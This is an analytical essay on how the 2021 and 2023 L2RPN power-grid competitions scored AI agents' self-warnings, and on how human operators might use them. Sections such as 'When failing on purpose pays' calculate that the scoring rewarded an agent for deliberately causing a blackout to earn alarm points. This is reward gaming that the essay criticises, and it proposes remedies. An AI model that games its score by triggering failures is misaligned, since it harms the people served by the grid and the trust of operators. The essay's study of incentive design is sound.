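Marot and colleagues did not pair the simple rule with either of the best entries. Anyone with full recordings of the 24 weeks could still do so without rerunning the agents, because alarms had no effect on the grid. They would apply the rule to each recording, enforce the attention budget and calculate the score. If the rule also warned of five of Xd_silly's eight failures, the agent's alarms would be no evidence that it knew anything about its own limits beyond what was visible on the grid. The alarms would be much better evidence of such knowledge if the rule warned of only one or two.

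### Eight failures are too few to rank the agents

Each agent failed only eight times, so the warned-failure rates are very uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals are 31–86% for Xd_silly and 22–78% for SupremaciaChina. The precision estimates also overlap, at roughly 3–13% for Xd_silly and 2–9% for SupremaciaChina.

The seven weeks that both agents failed don't separate them either, since each gave a valid warning in four.

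If the true rates were 63% and 50%, a test would need about 250 failures from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At one failure every three weeks, each agent would have to run for about 750 simulated weeks. That is a lot for a competition with many entries, but Lehna and colleagues later completed nearly 50,000 runs with three agents.

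The best answer to this objection is that the organisers needed to pick a winner rather than make a precise estimate, and Xd_silly also had the highest operational score. The small sample is a bigger problem for the claims about trust. Marot and colleagues suggest that Xd_silly may assess its own capabilities better than SupremaciaChina, but eight failures per agent are too few to settle that.

### When failing on purpose pays

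An agent that controls the grid can also control when the grid fails. Whether it would gain from this depends on how much each extra step of operation is worth in the score.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.utils.l2rpn_2020_scores*, which the 2021 scoring program builds on, charges a failed agent for all the demand in the rest of the scenario at the price of the most expensive generator. It then converts the total cost into points. A blackout from the first step gives −100, and the cost of an agent that does nothing gives 0. The cost of a reference run in which overloaded lines never trip gives 80, and lower costs give up to 100.

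Let D be the step at which the passive agent fails, and n the step at which the competing agent fails. If demand and running costs are constant, the operational score is approximately

−100 × (1 − n/D), if the agent fails before the passive one

80 × (n − D) / (2,016 − D), if it fails later

Each extra step therefore adds 100/D points before step D and 80/(2,016 − D) points after it. If the passive agent lasts one day, these values are 0.35 and 0.05, both small compared with the points an alarm can add.

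Suppose an agent has sent its last alarm and is sure to fail, but could hold on for one step beyond the ideal time. Failing at the ideal time raises the alarm score by at least 2.7 points, which adds 0.8 to the scenario score. Losing the extra step reduces the scenario score by 0.7 times the step's operational value. The agent therefore scores higher by failing early if the step is worth less than 1.14 operational points, which is true in any week in which the passive agent survives the first seven and a half hours and does not fail in the last six.

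The gain is much larger when the alarm would otherwise expire, as SupremaciaChina's did in the January week. If the agent had let an overloaded line bring the grid down seven steps after its last alarm instead of 15, it would have earned at least 66.7 alarm points instead of −200. That would have added 80 points to the scenario score, while the eight lost steps would have subtracted less than one. Letting the grid fail 40 minutes earlier would have raised the agent's final score by 3.3 points.

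An agent doesn't even have to be sure that it will fail. Imagine one that is at step 1,000, has no budget left and can still fail at the ideal time after its last alarm. The passive agent failed after a day. The possible scenario scores are roughly:

| What happens | Operational score | Alarm score | Scenario score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent lets the grid fail at the ideal time | 33 | 66.7 | 43 |
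| It keeps trying and completes the week | 80 | 100 | 86 |
| It keeps trying and fails soon after the alarm expires | 33 | −200 | −37 |

If these are the only outcomes, keeping the grid running is the better choice only if the agent has at least a 65% chance of completing the week. An agent with a 60% chance would score higher on average by causing a blackout, which is a bad incentive for training a control-room assistant.

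The organisers saw no sign of this in the two best entries, and they call that reassuring for the competition's design. RTE's code gives the minimum score when no line trips, but this rule would block only the crudest method, since an agent could leave an overloaded line alone until it trips.

The organisers could weaken the incentive by separating the alarm module from the rest of the agent. If the part that operates the grid doesn't receive earlier alarms or the attention budget as input, and its developers train it only on the operational score, training doesn't reward it for timing a failure.

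### Failures that nobody could foresee

The six alarms that came ten minutes before a failure may have been late through bad luck. If the grid failed ten minutes after an attack, any alarm sent in response would have come too late to count, yet it was scored as the worst possible warning.

If all six failures were unforeseeable, Xd_silly gave a valid warning of all five failures that it could have foreseen, and SupremaciaChina gave one for four out of five. But a late alarm doesn't prove that a failure was sudden, because the agent may have missed earlier signs. The organisers would have to compare the time of each attack with the time of each failure to tell the two cases apart.

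An agent could have sent an alarm in advance whenever losing one particular line would be fatal. The opponent had a 3% chance of attacking in any 45-minute period and ten possible targets, so the chance of an attack on that line was about 0.3%, or about 1% if it was four times as likely a target as each of the others. At least 99 in 100 such alarms would therefore have been false. The agent could send at most twelve alarms a week and did better to save them, so not sending them was reasonable even when it led to a score of −200.

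The organisers could fairly reply that their second rule could find such weaknesses, which operators who follow the N-1 standard do want to know about. But the 2021 alarm could only mean that the agent might fail soon. An agent could not use it to report that the grid was safe unless a certain line was lost. For the 2023 competition, RTE tied the signal to the attack itself.

### An alarm also depends on what it costs

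An agent may stay silent because it is confident or because it is saving its budget, and the score doesn't show which. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a related problem mathematically. In its model, several agents share one person, and each can search for missing information, ask the person or get on with other work. The model includes separate penalties for interrupting the person, using their time to answer and making a task wait.

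An agent's own uncertainty is not enough to determine when it should ask for help. An agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because it can do that work while it waits. Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. In the 2021 competition, a good alarm policy would similarly depend on the attention budget and the likely time of the next attack.

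DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show how to separate an agent's estimate of its own accuracy from its willingness to ask for help. They had eight language models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on each prediction or hand the case to a person. They controlled what the models knew about their own accuracy by telling them how often a simple prediction rule was right in similar cases. Some models preferred to act even when the rule's accuracy was only a little over 50%, while others usually handed over the case when it was above 90%.

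The models' estimates of their own accuracy varied independently of this. Their average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. One model, Mixtral 8x7B, greatly overestimated its accuracy but still handed over most cases, so how often it asked for help might not have revealed its overconfidence.

SupremaciaChina sent more alarms than Xd_silly. It may have predicted failure more often, or it may have sent alarms at a lower risk of failure. To find out which, the organisers could put each agent in many grid states, estimate its risk of failure in each by repeated simulation, and record how often it sent an alarm. Plotting alarm frequency against risk would show the level of risk at which each agent usually sent an alarm, and how consistently it did so.

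### Asking for a probability

An agent could also report its estimated risk of failure at every step and leave alarms to a separate rule. Researchers could then measure the agent's calibration by checking, for example, whether the grid failed after a fifth of the steps with a reported risk of about 20%.

A proper scoring rule rewards an agent for reporting the probability it actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, the average of (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an agent believes the risk is p, its expected score is

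p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Lower is better, and the sum is smallest when f equals p, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating or understating the danger. The 2021 score lacked this property because the best time for an alarm depended on the attention budget as well as the risk.

A good Brier score, like high accuracy, is easy to get when failures are rare. For Xd_silly, a failure was 3 to 11 steps away at only 72 of about 38,000 steps, so a constant forecast of 0.2% would have been close to correct at almost every step. Costa and colleagues therefore also calculate a skill score, which measures the improvement over an uninformed forecast.

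Xd_silly's total squared error depends heavily on what probability of failure an alarm stands for, which the 2021 rules did not define. If an alarm means that a failure is certain and silence means that it is impossible, the error is about 145, twice the 72 of the constant forecast. If an alarm means a 6% risk, the error is just below 72.

Costa and colleagues compared alarms with risk levels, using recordings from 40 epilepsy patients. Their timing rules were close to the competition's. For an alarm to count as correct, a seizure had to come at least ten minutes later, to leave time for medication, and within a further 20 to 50 minutes. With the simplest of their three models, alarms predicted 13% of seizures on average and did better than chance for 5 of the 40 patients. When the same model produced a risk level of low, moderate or high instead, the level was high before 28% of seizures,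 and the model did better than chance for 15 patients.

Part of the improvement probably came from a rule that blocked new alarms for some time after each one, much as an empty attention budget did. The probabilities were barely better than the uninformed forecast, with an average skill score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 means no better than that forecast and 1 is perfect. Changing the format can reveal more of what a model has learned without making the model well calibrated.

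*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes an agent that keeps updating the probability that it will eventually succeed and asks a stronger model for help when the expected benefit is large enough. The mathematical guarantee on its performance depends on how well calibrated those probabilities are, and in simulations poor calibration made the method fail.

To use these measures, the organisers would need each agent's estimated probability of failure at every step and the time of each failure. Few entries may have calculated this probability. SupremaciaChina's trained model produced a percentage, but it estimated the chance that an alarm was appropriate, not the chance that the grid would fail. Even with forecasts, agents would still have an incentive to fail on purpose, since an agent that has forecast a failure can improve its score by causing it.

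### How much could the agent handle alone?

A grid company might care less about probabilities than about how much work it can leave to the agent. Research on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer, measures this with a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers. Selective risk is its error rate on those cases, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines as

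selective risk = E[loss × accepted] / E[accepted]

where E is the average over all cases and "accepted" is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it declines. Raising the confidence required for an answer lowers coverage and, if the confidence is informative, also lowers the risk. If a model declines cases at random, its risk stays the same at every level of coverage, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out. That study also reports the coverage a model can achieve at a fixed target risk, which is probably the most useful figure for someone who has to decide how far to rely on it.

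The 2021 results give one point on such a curve for each agent. If an operator took over for an hour after every alarm and prevented every failure that had a valid warning, both agents would still run the grid alone about 97% of the time. Failures would drop from one every 17 days for both agents to one every 44 days for Xd_silly and one every 34 days for SupremaciaChina. These figures are optimistic because the operator might not succeed and the grid might fail later in the same week.

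To draw the whole curve, the organisers would need a measure of confidence to compare with different thresholds. For SupremaciaChina, they could vary the 70% threshold of its trained model. For Xd_silly, they might use the overload left after the best sequence of actions it found. They would have to record these values at every step, not only when the agent sent an alarm.

### Letting someone take over

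None of these measures show whether help would have prevented the failure. Testing that directly requires someone who can intervene. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test for simulated games and robot tasks. At each step, a weaker agent either acts itself or gives control to a stronger one, and it can take control back later.

The score is the reward from the task minus a penalty for each step under the expert's control. The right penalty depends on the user, so Danesh and colleagues repeat the test with penalties from zero up to the average reward per step and take the area under the resulting curve. They compare each method with an agent that asks for help at random and with a near-optimal one trained on the test conditions. They chose not to have people judge when an agent needs help, because people find this hard.

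One study tested 23 methods in 19 environments. No method was consistently the best, and all of them performed well below a near-optimal agent.

This approach avoids several problems with the alarm score. An unnecessary request carries a penalty, and a useful one improves the result. An agent gets no bonus for predicting a failure, so it has no incentive to cause one. Overall skill still affects the total, but the comparison with random requests shows how much the agent's timing adds.

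It would also take the organisers the most work. They couldn't use recordings from 2021, because the grid would develop differently as soon as the expert took over. They would need new runs and a program to act as the expert. A stronger agent might do if it could also shed load, which the competitors' agents couldn't.

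## How did the 2023 competition change the test?

In 2021 an agent had to judge whether it would fail soon. In 2023 it had to judge, for each line the opponent could attack, whether it could keep the grid running for another hour if that line were lost. Before any attack, it had to send an alert for each line whose loss it did not expect to survive. Each attack then tested the agent's judgement about that line.

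RTE organised the 2023 competition with the Paris Region (Île-de-France). The region offered up to €500,000 for a research project that the winner would carry out with RTE, while the 2021 prizes had totalled $13,000 (Jumelages et Partenariats, *France/Ile-de-France Region and RTE launch the "IA Challenge for Energy Transition"*, 2023, for the 2023 funding). Lefieux's *AI for power grid development studies and other AI applications* (2023) describes the agent's task as managing overloads, avoiding blackouts and sending alerts "when closer supervision is needed".

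The grid was also larger. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, lists 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators, with power sources based on France's expected mix for 2035. The organisers added storage and divided the grid into three zones in which an agent could act independently.

### Why the agent no longer had to foresee the attack

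Under the 2021 rules, an alarm about losing one specific line was almost always false, because an attack on that line was unlikely. An alert counts toward the 2023 reward only if the opponent attacks the line it names. If losing that line would bring the grid down nine times out of ten, the alert is right that often. The agent therefore has to predict what would happen after an attack, but not when the attack will come.

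This is close to the N-1 standard, and Grid2Op describes its simulated attacks as closely related to it. But N-1 rules out any overload after the loss of a line, while the competition allowed one if the agent could then keep the grid running.

An alert lasts for one five-minute time step. The reward code in Grid2Op compares each attack with the action the agent submitted for that step, before it could see the attack. If an agent flags a line at 14:00 but not at 14:05, it gets no credit for an attack at 14:05. The agent therefore has to repeat the alert at every step for as long as the danger lasts, rather than raise a single alarm as in 2021.

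### Four outcomes and a one-in-seven threshold

One hour after an attack, or earlier if the grid fails, the software gives the agent a reward. Grid2Op's documentation lists four default values:

| | Alert before the attack | No alert before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The agent survives the hour | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails within the hour | +2 | −10 |

The agent also gets +1 for completing the scenario. If it fails with no attack in the preceding hour, it gets 0.

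Let p be the probability that the agent would fail within an hour of losing a particular line. If that line is attacked, the expected rewards are:

with an alert: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

without an alert: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p

Alerting and staying silent have equal expected scores when 14p = 2, where p is the probability of failure. An alert therefore gives the higher expected score when p is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. The threshold is low because failing without an alert scores 12 points less than failing with one, which is six times the 2 points lost by giving an unnecessary alert instead of staying silent.

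To maximize its reward, an agent should therefore send an alert when, and only when, it estimates the risk to be above one in seven. Its alerts show whether it puts each line above or below that threshold, but they don't distinguish a 20% risk from a 90% one. Many alerts will also look wrong afterwards, because an agent that correctly flags lines with a 20% risk will survive four out of five of the attacks on them.

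The reward also separates knowledge from a fixed habit much better than the 2021 score did. The next table compares three ways of sending alerts, using the average reward per attack and leaving out the completion bonus:

| Share of attacks that the agent fails to survive | Never alerts | Always alerts | Alerts only before attacks it won't survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | −0.85 | 1.05 |
| 1 in 7 | −0.57 | −0.57 | 1.14 |
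| 30% | −2.30 | −0.10 | 1.30 |

An agent with no information about individual lines can do no better than the higher of the first two figures in each row. If the organisers published the share of attacks each agent survived, readers could see how far its alerts improved on that figure.

The code also allows attacks on several lines at once, and then it averages the alerts. When two lines are attacked and the agent raised an alert for only one, it gets 0 if it survives and −4 if it fails. The threshold is still one in seven, but p is now the risk of failure after losing both lines, which an agent that has only considered each line separately may underestimate.

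### The ranking used a different class

These values come from a reward that entrants could use for training. The competition's scoring program, included in Grid2Op (2023) as ScoreL2RPN2023, takes the assistant score from a different class, _AlertTrustScore. It multiplies that class's value at the last step of the scenario by 100 and sets any result below −300 to −300.

_AlertTrustScore can't simply copy the training reward, which is always +1 at the last step of a completed week, whatever alerts the agent has sent. With a plain copy, false alerts would have carried no penalty in any completed week, as in 2021. The class presumably adds up the results of the week's attacks before the program reads the total.

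It is uncertain whether the 2023 ranking uses the same four values. In 2021 the competition's class penalised an unwarned failure twice as heavily as the training reward did, so the one-in-seven threshold may not be exactly right for 2023. The maximum penalty to a scenario's result rose from 60 points in 2021, for an unwarned failure, to 75 in 2023, for an assistant score of −300 with a weight of 0.25.

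### No attention budget

The organisers removed the attention budget and set no other limit on alerts. Grid2Op's release notes list what an agent could observe about its alerts, including how long each had been active, the total number sent and the time since the last attack, but they list no budget. The reward code doesn't use the total either, so an agent could flag every line at every step, though it would lose points after each attack it survived.

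Without a budget, an agent had no reason to save alerts for later, so its silence was better evidence of confidence than in 2021.

The reward no longer reflects how much of an operator's attention the alerts would take. An alert for a line that the opponent never attacks does not lower the reward, even if the agent repeats it for the whole week. An operator might see the same five lines flagged for days and stop looking at them. To measure this burden, the organisers could publish the average number of lines under alert and how often that set of lines changed.

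### The sample agent

Grid2Op comes with a simple example of how to choose alerts, an agent called AlertAgent. Its default controller only reconnects lines that have dropped out, but a developer can replace it with a better one. At each step the code in Grid2Op (2023) does the following:

1. It lets the controller choose an action.
2. For each attackable line still in service, it simulates that action together with the loss of the line, one time step ahead.
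3. It ranks the lines by how many overloads their loss would cause. Where two are equal, the line whose loss leads to the highest loading comes first. A simulation that ends in failure counts as an overload on every line.
4. It sends alerts for at most the top 30% of the attackable lines, and only where the highest simulated loading is at least 99% of a line's limit.

Suppose there are ten attackable lines, so that the agent can flag three:

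| Line lost | Simulated overloads | Highest loading | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 120% | Yes |
| B | 1 | 150% | Yes |
| C | 1 | 105% | Yes |
| D | 1 | 102% | No, because three lines rank higher |
| E | 0 | 99.5% | No, because four lines rank higher |
| The other five | 0 | Below 99% | No |

The 30% cap is the closest thing to an attention budget in the 2023 software, but it is part of this agent, not a competition rule. It can also suppress justified alerts. If the grid were so weak that losing any of the ten lines would be fatal, the agent would still flag only three.

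AlertAgent's method is much like the second rule that Marot and colleagues tested after the 2021 competition, and it also leaves out how the controller would respond to the loss. Simulating the controller's moves for the full hour would come closer to what the alert is meant to predict. Agents in this edition had forecasts for the next hour, so they could have attempted this, though it would have taken many more calculations.

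### The assistant score decided first place

Artelys, a French company that specialises in optimisation, won the competition. Its white paper gives the scores of the top three entries without naming the other two:

| Entry | Total | Operational | Renewable | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Contender #2 | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Contender #3 | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

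The renewable score is higher when an agent curtails less wind and solar power. These figures come from the winner and not from the organisers, but they fit the weights in the scoring program:

total = 0.6 × operational + 0.15 × renewable + 0.25 × assistant

For Artelys this gives 36.91 + 12.77 + 15.28 = 64.96. The formula also reproduces the other two totals to within 0.01.

Artelys won the 2023 competition by 0.85 points, after gaining 3.0 points on Contender #2 through the assistant score. Without that score, Contender #2 would have been 2.2 points ahead. Artelys would also have come second if its assistant score had been 3.5 points lower. In 2021, by contrast, the top five would have finished in the same order on the operational score alone.

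Artelys concludes that its agent is better at foreseeing when it will fail, and the operational scores give this some support. Contender #2's operational score was slightly higher than Artelys's (although the white paper says Artelys had the top one), so Contender #2 probably didn't fail much more often. Better alerts are therefore a plausible reason for the 12-point gap in the assistant score. But the white paper doesn't report how many failures the agent warned of or how many of its alerts were unnecessary. It describes the parts of the agent that choose switching and generation changes, but not how the agent chose its alerts. The team's conference abstract, *Using Reinforcement and Optimization for grid operation* (Lair, Bossavy and colleagues, 2024), doesn't describe this either.

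The assistant score still depends on how well an agent runs the grid. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory* compares three versions of a later system on 208 week-long scenarios from the 2023 dataset. The versions differ in how they coordinate their moves across the three zones:

| Version | Weeks completed | Assistant score |
|---|---|---|
| Zones act independently | 135 | 35.07 |
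| Whole grid treated as one zone | 149 | 42.94 |
| Zones act in order of priority | 150 | 44.61 |

The assistant score varies by 9.5 points, which is most of the gap between Artelys and Contender #2, although the article doesn't mention any change in how the system sends alerts. Artelys acknowledges the connection and notes that a perfect agent would never need to send an alert.

### What the new design fixed and what it left out

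| | 2021 alarm | 2023 alert |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reports | It may fail soon | It could not cope with the loss of a named line |
| Location | One or more of three areas | Individual lines |
| Limit on warnings | Attention budget | None |
| Unnecessary warning | Uses budget but costs no points directly | −1 instead of +1 if the line is attacked |
| Sudden failure after an attack | −200 if the alarm came too late | Rewarded if the agent had flagged the line |
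| Failure with no attack in the last hour | Scored like any other failure | 0, with or without an alert |
| Completed week | 100, regardless of alarms | +1 in addition to the results of the attacks |

*The values for 2023 are those of the training reward.*

The 2023 competition penalizes false alarms even in a week without a failure. In a week with seven attacks, an agent that survives them all gets 7 + 1 = 8 points if it raised no alarms, but −7 + 1 = −6 if it flagged every attacked line. In 2021 it would have earned the full 100 in both cases.

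Completed weeks also provide more evidence. The 2021 competition tested an agent's foresight only when the agent failed, which happened eight times for each of the two best entries. In 2023, every attack was a test, including those the agent survived. If attacks came about once a day, as in 2021, 24 weeks would produce well over 100 tests per agent.

The alert does not cover failures that build up slowly. Demand may rise during planned maintenance until the agent runs out of remedies, and the agent could not use an alert to warn an operator about that. After an attack, the test covers only the first hour. If the line stays out and the grid collapses 65 minutes after the attack, an agent that raised no alert gets +1 for surviving the attack and 0 for the collapse. Artelys explains the limit as a reasonable time for a human operator to respond, but no human took over in the simulation, just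 as in 2021.

The reward is also no higher for earlier warnings. An agent that flags a line an hour before an attack gets the same reward as one that flags it in the last five minutes, although an operator could do much more with an hour's warning.

Some lines may be dangerous almost all the time, like line 93 in the 2022 environment that Lehna and colleagues used. If the 2023 grid had similar lines, an agent could have collected points by always flagging them, without assessing the grid's current state. A fixed list of the lines that caused most failures in training would be a useful baseline for judging an agent's alerts.

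The incentive to fail on purpose is weaker but hasn't disappeared. Once the opponent attacks a flagged line, the agent gets +2 if the grid then fails and −1 if it survives. Surviving also lets the agent earn +1 for each later attack it survives without flagging the line, and +1 for completing the week. With three attacks left, survival is worth 3 points and failure only 2. With one attack left, survival is worth 1 point, so an agent trained on this reward alone would do better to let the grid fail. The operational score discourages this, but least near the end of the week, when a blackout leaves little demand unserved.

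## What would an operator do with such warnings?

Neither competition involved a human operator, so the scores don't show whether anyone could have used the warnings. To prevent a blackout, an operator has to notice the warning, believe it, understand the situation in the time left and find a remedy that the agent missed.

A warning is useless if any one of these steps fails. Nobody seems to have measured how often grid operators succeed at any of them, but suppose, for illustration, that an operator manages each step four times out of five. All four would then succeed 41% of the time, and Xd_silly would have failed once every 22 days, compared with once every 44 if every valid warning had prevented a failure.

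### What fits into 35 minutes

The longer a remedial action takes, the less of the ideal 35 minutes an operator can spend studying the grid. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "Last Time To Decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still work. For an overload, this is the time at which the line will trip minus the duration of the action.

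Suppose an alarm sounds at 17:00 and a line will trip at 17:35, bringing down the grid. Suppose also that the only remedy is a sequence of four substation changes, as in the January week, and that the operator can make one change every five minutes, as the agents could. To finish by 17:30, the operator has to start by 17:15. That leaves 15 minutes to notice the alarm, decide to act on it, study the grid and find the sequence.

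| Warning before the failure | Time to decide if one change is enough | Time to decide if four are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55 minutes | 50 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 35 minutes | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | None |
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | Too late |

Three of the nine valid alarms from the two best entries came only 15 or 20 minutes before the failure. These alarms earned points, but an operator who needed to make four changes would have had no time to look for the right ones.

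Real switching may be slower. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes operators who give switching directions by telephone and have to coordinate with colleagues in the control room, at substations and at other companies.

The operator would also not know how long they had to decide, because a 2021 alarm included no estimate of when the grid would fail. A failure could come 15 minutes after an alarm or 55, and in most cases none followed. With an estimate of when the first line would trip, the operator could work out the latest time to decide.

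### Noticing the alarm and believing it

In a control room, an agent's alarm would compete with many others for the operator's attention. Four utilities attended simulator training at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, reports that managing alarms was a challenge for the operators there, and that rotating between stations made it harder. Fallon suggests using the same terms everywhere and linking each alarm to a help file.

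Xd_silly sent only about four alarms a week. Operators could easily miss them in an ordinary alarm list, but alarms this rare might stand out if the control room displayed them separately.

Long periods without warnings add to the out-of-the-loop problem. Mussi and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people who only supervise a machine soon become tired and less vigilant. This finding is about automation in general and does not come from a trial with grid operators.

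An operator would also get little practice in judging whether an alarm was right. At the competition's rates, someone on duty for 40 hours a week would see about 55 of Xd_silly's alarms a year, and a failure would follow about three of them within the valid window. The number would probably be even lower on a real grid, which doesn't lose a line to an attack every day.

Trusting an AI system too much is as dangerous as trusting it too little. Mussi and colleagues give the example of an operator who relies on the system's advice in an emergency and neglects the manual steps that would have relieved a line. An operator could also rely too much on the absence of a warning from an agent that calls for help. Xd_silly, for example, gave no valid warning before three of its eight failures.

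One small experiment shows how an experienced person may react to unfamiliar advice. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*, Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) tested an early prototype at PNNL that recommended remedies for problems on a simulated grid. The only participant was a research engineer who had worked for several utilities. Over three part-day sessions, he solved the same scenarios with and without the tool, in trials of about ten minutes.

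The tool did not significantly change his speed or the number of actions he took. His heart rate suggested a slightly higher mental load early in the trials with the tool. He often ignored its advice, and his average ratings on the different aspects of trust were between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5. This was partly because the tool identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, and because its recommendations often departed from normal practice.

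The trials suggest that an expert can find and carry out a remedy in well under 35 minutes, at least when the problem is already visible. But they had only one participant, so they can't show how operators in general would respond. He also played several control-room roles himself, which would have saved him some of the coordination that a real operator has to do.

### Taking over from an agent that keeps acting

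PNNL's training offers a way to measure how well an operator understands a situation. During the simulation, a trainer asked the operators what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected to happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. Fallon reports that these questions didn't capture all of the operators' thinking, because the operators moved quickly from describing the problem to planning a response.

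A 2021 alarm would have given operators little to plan with, since it suggested no action. Xd_silly could have passed on much more from its search for a remedy, such as the action sequences that came closest to working and the overloads they left. An operator would then know what the agent had already ruled out.

An agent that keeps acting after an alarm would also make a handover harder. In the January week, SupremaciaChina rearranged the grid after its last alarm, so an operator who began a study just after that alarm could have found a remedy for a configuration that was no longer in place. A control room would need a rule for when the agent stops acting, or at least a way for the operator to stop it.

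The last step, finding something the agent missed, is plausible mainly because operators can also shed load and ask neighbouring grid companies for help.

### The GridOptions study

The best recent evidence from grid operators concerns a tool that sends no alarms about its own limits. The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses software called GridOptions in its control room to find ways to rearrange substations so that no line will be overloaded in the next 24 hours. The software produces a set of plans that differ in complexity and in how well they relieve the lines. Control room staff compare the plans and either choose one and carry out the switching or reject them all.

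Viebahn and colleagues tested the tool with all eight senior operators who used it, one at a time, in the control room. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks. In a later session, three of them used the tool freely and then rated its usability and their workload.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Average | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
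| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |

Four operators completed every task without help. Two asked only about the substation drawings, and the other two needed help more often, but nobody failed a task. As a group, they had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them.

These are good results for the interface. They are much weaker evidence about decisions in a crisis, because the operators were analysing the next day's congestion and had no deadline. The workload of zero also comes from only three people, two of whom Viebahn and colleagues had picked for their excellent results in the tasks. The study did not compare them with operators working without the tool.

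The tool never gave poor advice during the test, so the study can't show whether operators would notice poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this gap, the most important in the study, and add that high workload or stress might lead to different results.

*GridOptions Tool*, a paper by the software's developers, reports that the software's plans are a significant improvement on the strategies operators already knew. Better plans might well lead to better decisions, but this comparison of plans does not test whether operators decide better with the tool than without it.

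There appears to be no published study in which grid operators received an agent's warnings and then tried to prevent the failures. Such a study would need a simulator, several operators, and the same scenarios run with and without warnings. It should also include false alarms at a realistic rate, since operators who know every alarm is real will believe all of them.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a similar comparison in a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group of participants worked from on-screen procedures. The other also had an AI panel that gave the cause of a predicted failure before the alarm sounded, together with a short version of the procedure. A grid version could add a third group that received only an alarm, as in 2021, to show how much the explanation helps.

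### How current projects treat warnings

Much of the European work on this question takes place in AI4REALNET, a project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. The project has a budget of about €4 million and runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to the 2026 slides by Bessa, its coordinator.

Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out the project's three ways of sharing control:

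- The AI system analyses the situation and may offer options, but a person carries out every action.
- The person and the AI system can both decide and act, and they keep each other informed.
- The AI system runs tasks by itself, and a person can take over in detail if something goes wrong.

The third category is closest to what the 2021 competition assumed. The framework also calls for uncertainty estimates, so that people know the limits of the system they are using. GridOptions, which belongs in the first category, still lacks these estimates. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want it to prove reliable in that category before anyone explores the more advanced modes. They also suggest that it could alert operators when it recommends an action they haven't seen before.

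In 2026 the project passed some of its software to LF Energy under the name AINETUS. Its screen shows alerts next to recommended actions, in separate panels. In an example from Mussi and colleagues, one alert reports an overloaded line and another warns of the risk from losing a line that is still in service. The second resembles a 2023 alert, but it describes a danger to the grid and doesn't predict whether an agent could cope.

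AINETUS also includes failure prediction. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator that it needs help when it has too little data to work autonomously. Missing data triggers this alert, rather than an expected failure.

| Work | Status in 2026 | What the operator gets |
|---|---|---|
| GridOptions | In use at TenneT | Plans for the next 24 hours |
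| AINETUS | Open-source prototype | Alerts, recommendations and failure prediction |
| "Smart alarm management" in AINETUS | Planned | Not yet specified |
| Two-way version of GridOptions | Design | Plans that the operator can refine with the software |

LF Energy's project page lists AINETUS at the "Sandbox" stage, its label for early projects. In slides from February 2026, Bessa announced that the partners would bring the components together on a virtual machine at RTE in April. This would be a step towards testing the software as a whole, but it would not mean that RTE was using it to run the French grid. The programme for LF Energy's September summit (LF Energy, 2026) included a talk on AINETUS as decision support for operators.

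AI4REALNET has also prepared tests with people. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for assessing operators' trust and workload. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* plans two validation campaigns. Judging by the titles on the project's CORDIS publication list, the GridOptions study was its only published test with grid operators as of May 2026.

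AI4REALNET is also developing a "Human Assessment Module" that estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram, which could replace a fixed attention budget. An assistant with these estimates could hold back a minor alert when the operator was overloaded. The estimates would have to be accurate, because a wrong one could delay an important alert.

### Calling for help or offering options

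The 2021 rules assume an agent that runs the grid and calls a person when it gets into trouble. With GridOptions, the person makes every decision and the software only proposes plans.

The main argument for letting an agent act is that it saves operators' attention. Even if an operator had taken over for an hour after every alarm, the two best 2021 entries would have run the grid alone about 97% of the time. This matters because many grid companies can't find enough experienced staff, according to VDE (2026), the German electrical engineering association. An agent can also search through combinations of moves and carry them out faster than a person.

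This arrangement is weakest at the handover, because the operator may have paid little attention for hours and must take over a situation that is already too hard for the agent.

A tool that offers the operator options avoids most of these problems. The operator has been following the situation and making the decisions, so no handover is needed, and regular use keeps their skills in practice. Viebahn and colleagues also argue that showing the evidence for and against several plans makes people less likely to trust the software too much or too little. This is reasonable, but their study didn't test it.

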